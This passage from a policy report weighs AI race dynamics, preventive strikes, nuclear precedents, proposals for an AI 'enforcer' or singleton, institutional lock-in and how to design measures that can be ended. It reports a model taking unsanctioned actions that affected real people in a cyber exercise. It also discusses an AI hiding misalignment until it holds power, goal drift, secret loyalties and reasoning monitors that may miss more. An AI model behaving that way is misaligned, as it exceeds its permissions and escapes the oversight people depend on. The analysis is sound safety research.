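In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to try to work out when two countries would race. In their model, two identical countries each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a steady pace or to speed up by neglecting safety. Exactly one country gets there first, and speeding up makes the resulting AGI riskier.

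To illustrate such a game with invented numbers, suppose building AGI first is worth 10 to a country and building it second is worth 2. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that speeds up alone has an 80 per cent chance. An AGI built in haste lowers the payoff for both countries, whoever built it.

| Cost to each country if the AGI is built in haste | Both go steadily | One speeds up alone | Both speed up |
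|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 each | 6.8 for the fast country, 2.0 for the other | 4 each |
| 4 | 6 each | 5.2 for the fast country, 0.4 for the other | 2 each |

In the first row, each country does better by speeding up whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 6. In the second row, a country should go steadily if it trusts its rival to do the same, and speed up if it expects its rival to speed up. Reliable inspections would therefore help a great deal in the second case and very little in the first. With these numbers, going steadily is the best choice whatever the rival does only if haste harms each country by more than 12, which is more than winning is worth. Abraham and colleagues reach the same general result. Countries tend to race when being first is worth more than the risks. When the risks are greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable.

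The Lowy Institute calls the worst version of this race a "suicide region", in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it. Tan models the race as a contest to move first, in which both players bear part of the damage if AGI goes wrong. A country can't avoid that damage by staying behind, so fear of catastrophe restrains it less than one might expect.

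*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage to the choices. The United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in the paper's simplest game each does best by sabotaging the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry more unstable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries. Models of this kind can show which beliefs matter, and in all the models discussed here the important one is how much a country thinks it gains by being first. They can't estimate how likely a war is, because their payoffs are assumptions.

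*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, reaches a similar conclusion by examining what pushes states towards such attacks. According to the newsletter Import AI, it finds an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever is first. Publicly predicting all this, even to argue for caution, may therefore make an attack slightly more likely.

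War games use human players instead of equations. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and AI companies over several simulated years, and its designers have reviewed 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports their observation that companies usually start racing, and stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. The designers also observed that governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In a session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

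RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US government. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. In the exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and its members needed above all to know who was responsible. In a real crisis, a government might mistake a rogue AI for a foreign attack and retaliate against a country that was also a victim.

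These games are weak evidence about what real leaders would do. The players lose nothing if they start a war, and the moderator's announcement about Taiwan was the designers' judgement. But players in different games, under different rules, became more aggressive for the same reason as in the models.

### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, the closest historical precedent for the position an entente would want. Some people urged it to use this advantage before losing it. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote soon after the war that a ruthlessly realistic America would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, whom Hendrycks and colleagues cite, argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted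 international control of atomic energy.

The American government began with an offer, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear facilities and inspect every country, and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

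President Truman didn't start a preventive war, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. That summer, American intelligence still thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Spies had given Soviet physicists the American design, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of it.

The outcome counts against both strategies. The Baruch Plan was much like an entente, in that the United States had a monopoly and offered to share the benefits, but the Soviet Union preferred to build its own bomb. A preventive war would have been based on an estimate that was wrong by four years, and it might have killed millions to prevent a situation the world has so far survived. Survival doesn't show that the risk was small, since the Cuban crisis might have ended differently. But anyone who said in 1946 that the world could not live with a Soviet bomb would have been wrong about the next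 eighty years.

The comparison between superintelligence and the atomic bomb is weakest on how much the winner could do. A few atomic bombs did not let the United States inspect or occupy the Soviet Union, but a superintelligence might let its owner do both without a large army. The comparison is stronger on spying, because people smuggled out the design of the bomb and could probably smuggle out a model that fits on a pocket-sized drive.

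Amodei compared the benefits that his proposed coalition would share to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that spread civilian nuclear technology from the 1950s. Iran received its first research reactor under that programme in 1967, twelve years before a revolution replaced its friendly government with a hostile one. The coalition could protect itself against such a change by keeping its models at home and offering AI over the internet, because it could then cut off a hostile government's access, whereas it couldn't recall a copy of a model. Recipients would notice that the coalition could also cut them off for any other reason.

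### Osirak and Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce plutonium for bombs. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the raid forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Her findings complicated the view, common for years, that the raid was a model of successful prevention. A decade after the raid, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The Gulf War of 1991 and the inspections that followed stopped it, and the inspectors found facilities that no one outside Iraq had known about.

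Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the American campaign as an example of the pre-emption they have in mind. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. A leaked American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon later said up to two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

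Eight months after those strikes, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a larger war on Iran. It is too early to know whether the two campaigns have ended Iran's chances of building a bomb or convinced its leaders, or their successors, that they need one. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so data centres are already military targets.

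Some of these problems would probably be worse with AI. Reactors and uranium stockpiles can't be copied, but an AI developer can keep copies of a model and its training code in many places. An attack on the largest data centre would then interrupt training without destroying the developer's existing work. The attacked government would probably disperse its chips, keep inspectors out and move the work into the military, much as Iraq moved its nuclear programme into hiding. If the target were China, it could also retaliate far more forcefully than Iraq or Iran.

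AI favours the attacker in one respect, because two years is a very long time in AI but a short one for a nuclear programme. If researchers used a two-year delay to make real progress on alignment, it might be worth more than the ten years that Israel gained at Osirak. But the attack would delay only the project it hit, and everyone else, including the attacker, could keep racing. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence will slow AI progress without halting it for good.

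### What could be rebuilt

Force does some damage that people can repair and some that they can't:

| What a state could lose or cause | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| An interrupted training run | Yes, usually from a saved copy |
| A destroyed data centre | Yes, in months or a few years if new chips are available |
| Destroyed chip factories | Yes, but it might take a decade or more |
| Inspectors' access to a country | Sometimes, if its government agrees |
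| A stolen or leaked model | No, because no one can prove that every copy is gone |
| A nuclear war | No |
| A winner that no one can overrule | Probably not |

A strike on an empty data centre therefore looks like one of the more reversible measures in this report, but because the target can rebuild, a lasting delay would require repeated strikes. Suppose each strike delays a rival by two years and has a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. Holding the rival back for twenty years would take ten strikes, with a cumulative chance of nuclear war of about 40 per cent. A single strike makes more sense as a way to gain time for another measure, such as a treaty, but it would also make the treaty harder to negotiate.

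Racing for dominance is less violent at the start, and a government can stop racing at any time until it wins. After that, only the winner can decide whether to give up its advantage. In 1946 the United States offered to surrender its nuclear monopoly only after everyone else had accepted inspections. A coalition with superintelligence would have at least as much reason to insist that the others go first.

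## A single aligned AI as the enforcer

A coalition that won the race to superintelligence would still consist of people, and its rivals would have little reason to trust them. Some writers therefore propose giving the power to stop dangerous projects to an AI that answers to no single government or company. Unlike the AI in a pivotal act, which would do one job and stop, this one would keep stopping such projects for generations, perhaps forever.

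Such an AI would be what Bostrom calls a singleton in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Besides enforcing rules, it would control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A singleton could be a world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. Bostrom imagines that the machine could be almost invisible from day to day and only guarantee a few background conditions, such as security. He warns against assuming that it would be as rigid and meddlesome as a large human bureaucracy, though some singletons would be.

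He is attracted to a singleton because it could end arms races and solve other problems that independent states fail to solve. But he points out that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake it or inspire its reformers. A good one might keep a variety of societies within it as insurance, although it could abolish them if it later went bad.

### A guardian that is meant to leave

Goertzel's AI Nanny is a singleton with a time limit. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, describes an AI about as far above humans as humans are above apes, connected to surveillance systems all over the world and in command of a vast number of robots. Its designers would give it these goals, among others:

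- keep its original goals, and don't rapidly become more intelligent;
- prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to do its job;
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity;
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance;
- listen to thoughtful people who think it has misunderstood its goals;
- hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

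Goertzel thinks no one can halt technology, that small groups will be able to do more and more damage with it, and that humans will be less and less able to keep watch. He also thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stays friendly while making itself vastly more intelligent, and would give humanity time to work on that harder problem. He dislikes the idea, but compares it to government, which he also dislikes and considers necessary.

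According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argue that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a fully friendly AI. They are probably right about Goertzel's version. He limits the Nanny's intelligence but not its power, and for two centuries it would have to decide what counts as a threat and what most people would oppose.

The handover is also not fully reassuring, because control would pass to another AI and not back to people. Someone would have to build that successor while the Nanny was suppressing technologies that might threaten it, so the Nanny would have to recognise the one dangerous project it should allow. The journal version of the proposal, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that holds back superintelligence forever.

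Goertzel accepts that installing a Nanny would require either far more cooperation between governments than exists today or one party acting without anyone's permission. The project would therefore carry the dangers of a worldwide agreement or a pivotal act, in addition to any of its own.

### How an AI could keep a constitution in force

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill describes another version, in which decision-makers could use AGI to enforce a written constitution. They would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it the power to do so and store copies of it in many places. From time to time, they would restart the original to check that the AIs doing the daily work still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, whose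 views about their own text would be decisive.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines in detail whether such an arrangement could last. The researchers assume an AGI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but don't think superintelligence is necessary. They argue that an institution run by such AIs could pursue almost any set of aims for millions of years, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself.

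The institution would first have to store its aims without error. Written texts are poor at this, because no one can ask the Bible's writers about genetic engineering. A stored AI could answer new questions, especially if the founders had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with it. If engineers learned to copy human minds into computers, the founders could store copies of their own.

Computers can protect such data by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. Suppose ten sites each have a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year, and the institution replaces lost copies within the year. The chance of losing all ten in the same year is then 1 in 10²⁰, which is negligible even over a million years. But this holds only if the sites fail independently. If a war or a software flaw had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying all ten, the stored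 aims would probably not last 10,000 years. Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could erase them. Natural disasters on that scale are rare, and machines with nuclear power could survive years without sunlight.

The next requirement is AIs that carry out the aims faithfully. The three researchers think this is easier than the problem AI companies face, because the AIs need only be about as capable as humans and have values close enough to what the founders wanted. Because the institution would have no competitors, it could also use slow and expensive methods, such as studying every part of an AI before trusting it.

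An AI that starts out faithful may drift, because it has to keep learning about the world and what it learns may alter its goals. The institution could frequently reset its AIs to a tested state, or have them supervised by copies that had learned less and so were less likely to have drifted. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give them the evidence in different orders and have them vote. If each of nine copies had an independent 5 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would be about 1 in 30,000. Voting would not help, however, if one persuasive argument could change all nine in the same way.

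A sufficiently cautious institution could protect itself from such arguments by never exposing its AIs to them. It could stop its own philosophical research, and everyone else's if it had the power, or even halt technological development so that no unfamiliar questions arose. Even an incoherent set of values could last if the institution kept everyone from examining it.

Finally, the institution would have to withstand its enemies. It could produce far more loyal AIs than there were people, and use them to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or escaping into space. The most extreme option the researchers consider is to have an AI watch each person all the time, though they think much less surveillance would probably be enough. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. The researchers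 cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Watching one person would therefore cost about $400 a year after three decades at the slow rate, or about $300 a year after one decade at the fast rate.

### Why it could outlast every earlier regime

Earlier rulers also wanted to stay in power forever. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that stopped them and explains why none might stop an institution of this kind:

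| What ended past regimes | Example | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies |
| Ageing and death of rulers | New leaders changed the direction of the Soviet Union and China | AIs don't age, and copies survive accidents and assassinations |
| Changing values | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | No group with new values could grow strong enough to take over |
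| Revolt | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop it | Loyal AIs do the soldiers' work and outnumber any rebels |

The historical evidence that ageing matters much is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. However, an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. This is consistent with rulers who escape old age usually losing power for another reason. By contrast, an AI-run institution could remove all four causes at once.

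Finnveden and his colleagues are confident about storage and about protection from enemies, but less confident about faithful execution, because they can't rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since an institution could achieve that by letting everything stagnate. Over much longer periods, they think an alien civilisation is the most likely thing to disrupt it. They discuss what would be possible and say little about how likely anyone is to do it.

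Founders with very different goals could use the same methods. An AI could guarantee elections and basic rights, enforce a ban on terrible weapons, or make everyone honour one religion. The three researchers think it might be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent later.

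A government could make its rule permanent without deciding to at the start. It could invest enough in loyal AIs to feel safe for a few decades, use that time to extend its expected life to a few centuries, and keep extending it. Each step might look like ordinary prudence, and opponents would have no obvious moment to object.

### Four different failures

The AI may be misaligned and hide this until it controls the robots and the weapons. If it does, no one will be able to stop it, because it will have enough power to defeat every threat.

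The AI may also be aligned with a badly written goal. Goertzel wants his Nanny to avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose, but that would not protect an unpopular minority from persecution that most people approved of. He raises the objection that the Nanny may not let people fix such a mistake once they notice it. His answer is to give it the goal of listening to people who think it has misunderstood, but he admits that it could misinterpret that goal too. This goal also covers only misunderstandings, and the Nanny might correctly understand and enforce a goal that was itself a mistake.

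Even if the constitution is well worded and the AI follows it faithfully, someone may still capture the AI. The people who set it up could do so before it starts running, for instance by writing the constitution in their own favour or having an engineer build in a secret loyalty. Later, anyone strong enough could seize any procedure for giving it new instructions. Better alignment research does not prevent this, because it makes the AI more obedient to whoever gives the orders.

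The hardest failure to notice is when an AI faithfully enforces its founders' sincere beliefs long after everyone else has outgrown them. The US Constitution of 1787 required states to return people who had escaped from slavery. It also stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808 and barred any amendment to that clause until then. Madison owned slaves. If his ghost had been the final judge of the Constitution, as in MacAskill's comparison, later Americans would have had to persuade him or wait for him to permit an amendment. People living under such an AI might not know what they had lost if it had suppressed the debates that would have changed their minds.

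### Correction against capture

If the AI's goals are badly worded or become outdated, people need a way to change them. But a would-be tyrant could capture any procedure for doing so. Making the AI impossible to correct would prevent later capture, but it would also make all its original mistakes permanent.

Suppose an enforcer has a 20 per cent chance of starting with a serious mistake. If no one can correct it, the chance of a lasting disaster is also 20 per cent, but a correction procedure that works nine times out of ten would reduce that to 2 per cent. Now suppose the procedure also gives a tyrant a 0.5 per cent chance each year of taking control and then closing the procedure to everyone else. Over a century, the total chance of a lasting disaster would rise to about 41 per cent. In this example, correction would be worth allowing only if the yearly chance of capture was below about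 0.2 per cent.

This comparison favours the uncorrectable enforcer too much, because it assumes that mistakes exist only at the start. Values that seem right to nearly everyone today may seem terrible in three hundred years, so the chance that an unchangeable constitution contains a serious mistake also rises with time. No one knows which chance rises faster.

As a compromise, the enforcer could accept changes made by a legitimate procedure and reject all others. Finnveden and his colleagues think an institution could probably prevent revolutions and still let people change it by voting. MacAskill's check against the original AI could work with this if the original treated properly approved amendments as part of its goal. Otherwise, the original would mistake every amendment for drift and reverse it.

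The AI would then have to decide what was legitimate. If two governments each claimed to have won an election, or a parliament voted under threat from the army, the enforcer would choose whose instructions counted. People couldn't overrule that choice, because the AI would also have to decide whether their order to reverse it was legitimate. Voters might also depend on the AI for their information, so it could influence a vote to block an amendment without breaking any rule.

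A different compromise lets an AI refuse orders but not resist correction, and Anthropic has adopted something like it for its own models. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company worries that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusal could once stop an illegitimate seizure of power. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help with one, as a conscientious soldier would, even if the order comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether someone gains power through a fair process, stays accountable for it and acts openly. But Anthropic also wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, including decisions to retrain it or shut it down.

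These rules are meant for an assistant, and the company urges extreme caution about giving any AI power that people could not take back. An enforcer built on the same rules would be correctable, so someone could also take control of it. A tyrant who controlled the computers could retrain a model that refused to cooperate, or replace it with one that would comply. Refusal would at least delay the tyrant, and people might notice and respond in the meantime.

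### What anyone can verify in late 2026

Whatever compromise its designers chose, they would have to know that the AI had the goals they meant to give it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is one of the most detailed attempts to show this for existing models. The company argued, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one had noticed. It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

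METR published its assessment of that argument in October 2026 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called it relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but they wrote that it made no redactions and that they didn't change their conclusions. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

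Limited ability could not make an enforcer AI safe, because its designers would make it powerful enough to defeat everyone. The case for its safety would depend entirely on the alignment evidence, which METR found weakest.

Existing models also sometimes go beyond their instructions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. The runs show that a model can overstep an ordinary assignment, though not that it was plotting anything. An enforcer's assignment would also lack clear limits.

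Better test results would also prove less than they seem to. If an AI passes n independent tests without failing, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Testers would therefore need about three million tests without a failure to show that it fails less than once in a million decisions. At that failure rate, an enforcer that made a thousand important decisions a day would still make about 73 serious errors in Goertzel's 200 years. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble the real decisions, but no test can reproduce the moment when an AI first has power over everyone.

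The crucial question is therefore whether good behaviour carries over to new situations, and Anthropic reported encouraging results in May 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is very different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. When the researchers trained models directly on cases like those in the test, scores on that test improved but results on separate audits did not, so a high score does not by itself show that a model will behave well elsewhere.

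By December the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, was more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team thinks that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble may therefore miss more. His team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly, and the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would need such methods.

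The two findings are compatible, because some kinds of training can carry over surprisingly well in some experiments even though no one can yet predict which training will carry over to which situation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AIs might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether companies have just trained their models to do well on the tests. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) writes that he considers most current models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

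The evidence doesn't rule out a trustworthy enforcer. It comes from companies that release new models every few months, whereas Finnveden and his colleagues imagine an institution that could spend decades on testing. Such an institution would have that time once it dominated the world, but its founders probably won't have it before then. If they are hurrying to stop a dangerous rival, they will have to rely on existing methods, which in late 2026 can't justify giving any AI final authority.

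### The dispute over handing over decisions

In November 2026, whether people should ever give an AI such authority became a public argument. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once an AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

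Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants people to keep "agency over the future". Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei, who had said in February that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decided worse.

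Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report, and *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that he had not addressed his previous remarks.

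Amodei's stated position rules out an AI enforcer with final authority, and the rivals who criticised him reject one too. His distinction is useful but least clear for enforcement. Shutting down one illegal data centre is a task, while an AI that decides which data centres are illegal, everywhere and without appeal, is governing. A government could move from the first to the second by delegating a little more each year, without ever voting on it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a similar outcome in which no one formally gives up power but people no longer understand the systems that run finance and politics.

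A world has only one AI enforcer at a time, with no earlier record to judge it by, and perhaps no one could recall it. Supporters of delegation often use the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should let the cars drive if they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. But the evidence for the cars' safety comes from many separate journeys, and the maker can recall a model that proves dangerous.

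### The case for an enforcer of peace

The best argument for accepting these dangers is that having no enforcer is dangerous every year. If the chance of a war or an attack that destroys civilisation is 0.5 per cent a year, the chance over 200 years is 63 per cent. An enforcer that prevented all such disasters but had a 20 per cent chance of going permanently wrong at the start would be safer over any period longer than about 45 years. If the yearly risk never falls, almost any one-time gamble that removes it looks better over a long enough period.

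The argument's assumptions may be wrong. Treaties, better defences or a less warlike politics might reduce the yearly risk without a singleton. The enforcer would also have its own yearly risks, from drift and capture, and a state that expected an AI to take away its independence might start the war the AI was meant to prevent. Bostrom himself counts the attempt to create a singleton by force among the dangers.

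Finnveden and his colleagues describe a more peaceful way to begin. States often fail to make peace because neither side can trust the other to keep its promises after the balance of power shifts. If designers could reliably give an AI any goal they chose, two rivals could agree on a compromise, build an AI with that compromise as its goal, and give it enough military power to enforce it. Each side would then have to trust the AI instead of the other's future leaders, and would need to check that the other had not secretly made the AI loyal to its own side.

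Such a bargain also has to be made early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that some agreements to share power are feasible only before AI progress accelerates sharply. States are more likely to accept fair terms while none knows who will win, because a country that already had superintelligence could impose its own terms. The rivals would therefore have to choose the enforcer's constitution at a time when neither could verify that the AI would obey it.

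## Designing measures that can be ended

The founders of an AI enforcer might have one chance to get its constitution right. People who draft a treaty or a law have more room for mistakes, because they can settle in advance who may end it, when, and on what evidence. But nearly every such provision also makes the measure easier to evade or abandon, so the drafters have to decide how much protection to give up for the ability to end it.

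### What happens if no one decides

A good design allows for the fact that parliaments and councils often fail to agree. The philosopher Toby Ord prefers a moratorium, which stays in force until someone decides to lift it, to a pause that lapses by itself.

Suppose a council reviews a ban every two years, deadlocks in 30 per cent of reviews and otherwise decides correctly. If the ban needs renewal, a deadlock ends it; if it is a moratorium that lasts until the council votes to end it, a deadlock leaves it in place. If the danger lasts through five reviews, the ban that needs renewal has an 83 per cent chance of lapsing too soon, while the moratorium would survive all five. Once the danger has passed, the moratorium has a 30 per cent chance of outliving its purpose by at least one review, but only about a 0.2 per cent chance of outliving it by at least five. Such a council should therefore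 choose the moratorium, especially if a lapse could be fatal and a late ending would only delay the benefits by a few years.

If the council's members profit from the ban, they will vote to keep it rather than deadlock. An expiry date then helps only if renewal also needs the votes of people who don't profit. Even then, the ban may last through several renewals. Congress renewed the PATRIOT Act powers several times before a deadlock ended them. A deadline can also make a measure permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

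Different parts of a measure can have different defaults. A ban on large training runs could stay until someone lifts it, while the power to search homes lapses every year unless renewed. The drawback is that inspectors might lose that power just when they needed it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a draft federal AI law would have overridden state AI laws for only three years. Putting the expiry date on the override is sensible because, if the federal rules failed, the states would get their powers back without having to win a vote in Congress.

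### Conditions for lifting a ban

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with "strong public buy-in". Both conditions are reasonable, but neither specifies who decides whether it has been met. A government could always find a dissenting scientist to justify keeping the ban, or appoint a sympathetic panel to end it. A safety test score is easier to check, but developers can train an AI to pass the test, and a test written now may not suit the AI of 2040.

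Written conditions are safer if meeting them changes the default without immediately ending the ban. The ban could stay until a panel found the conditions met, then lapse a year later unless the council voted to keep it. Officials who wanted to keep it would have to say so in public and win the vote. The ban would end wrongly only if the panel made a mistake and the council failed to correct it. If the panel is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the council independently deadlocks 30 per cent of the time, the chance of both is 1.5 per cent.

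### Starting small

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues set out stages for building up to their treaty. Their estimates suggest the early stages could achieve little alone. If the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the two countries didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

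Early stages can reveal faults while they are still easy to fix. Suppose a full inspection regime has a 10 per cent chance of going permanently wrong, and a two-year trial would cut that by five percentage points. If the trial itself gives no protection, it delays the regime's protection by two years. If the regime would remove 80 per cent of a risk that runs at 2 per cent a year, the delay adds about 3 points of risk, so the trial is worthwhile. If the risk runs at 4 per cent a year, the delay adds about 6 points, and the regime should start at full strength.

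If drafters publish the timetable, everyone will also know when to hoard chips. They could keep the later stages secret, but then no one could object to those stages. Each new stage should at least require a new decision, because otherwise the trial only postpones the full regime.

A related choice is to cover only large clusters of chips. A rule for sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more would affect a few companies and no private homes. But Barnett thinks governments would probably also need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Without them, better training methods would soon make a narrow rule useless, even if it remained law. The rule would therefore be of little use to a tyrant, but it would also be a poor way to enforce a halt of several decades.

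### Sharing control

Members of a treaty can require several governments to agree before inspectors use their strongest powers. Scher and colleagues want few governments to have a say in amendments, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. In their draft, the two founding members must agree on everything, which means either can keep the halt going forever.

A third member government would make majority voting possible. Suppose each of the three has an independent 10 per cent chance in a given year of wanting to turn the inspectors on its opponents. If any one of them could give the order, the chance of abuse would be 27 per cent, but if two had to agree, it would be about 3 per cent. Two governments could also end the halt over the third's objections. The drawbacks are that an urgent inspection might have to wait for a second government's vote, and that two careless governments could end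 a halt that a careful one rightly wanted to keep. A third member would also be hard to find, because Washington would reject any government likely to side with Beijing, Beijing would reject any likely to side with Washington, and neither wants to be outvoted on its own security.

### Auditors, judges and reporters

Outside auditors would give the people in charge better evidence than a developer's word. The White House has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the auditing at first, because no private market for it exists, and could later hand the work to auditors it has approved.

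Auditors also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a blueprint under which a developer may release a model if the government's evaluators are late. The strength of the testing requirement would then depend on how many staff CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, had. If five developers each finished six models a year and two teams took four weeks over each, the teams would test 26 of the 30, and the other four would be released untested. If developers had to wait instead, the queue would grow, and a government that wanted to halt AI quietly could do so by cutting the testers' budget.

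These plans provide for audits of developers, but someone also has to audit the regulator, for instance by publishing how many permits it refused and how many searches found nothing. Courts can do part of this auditing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court. Congress would receive every order, and no federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way.

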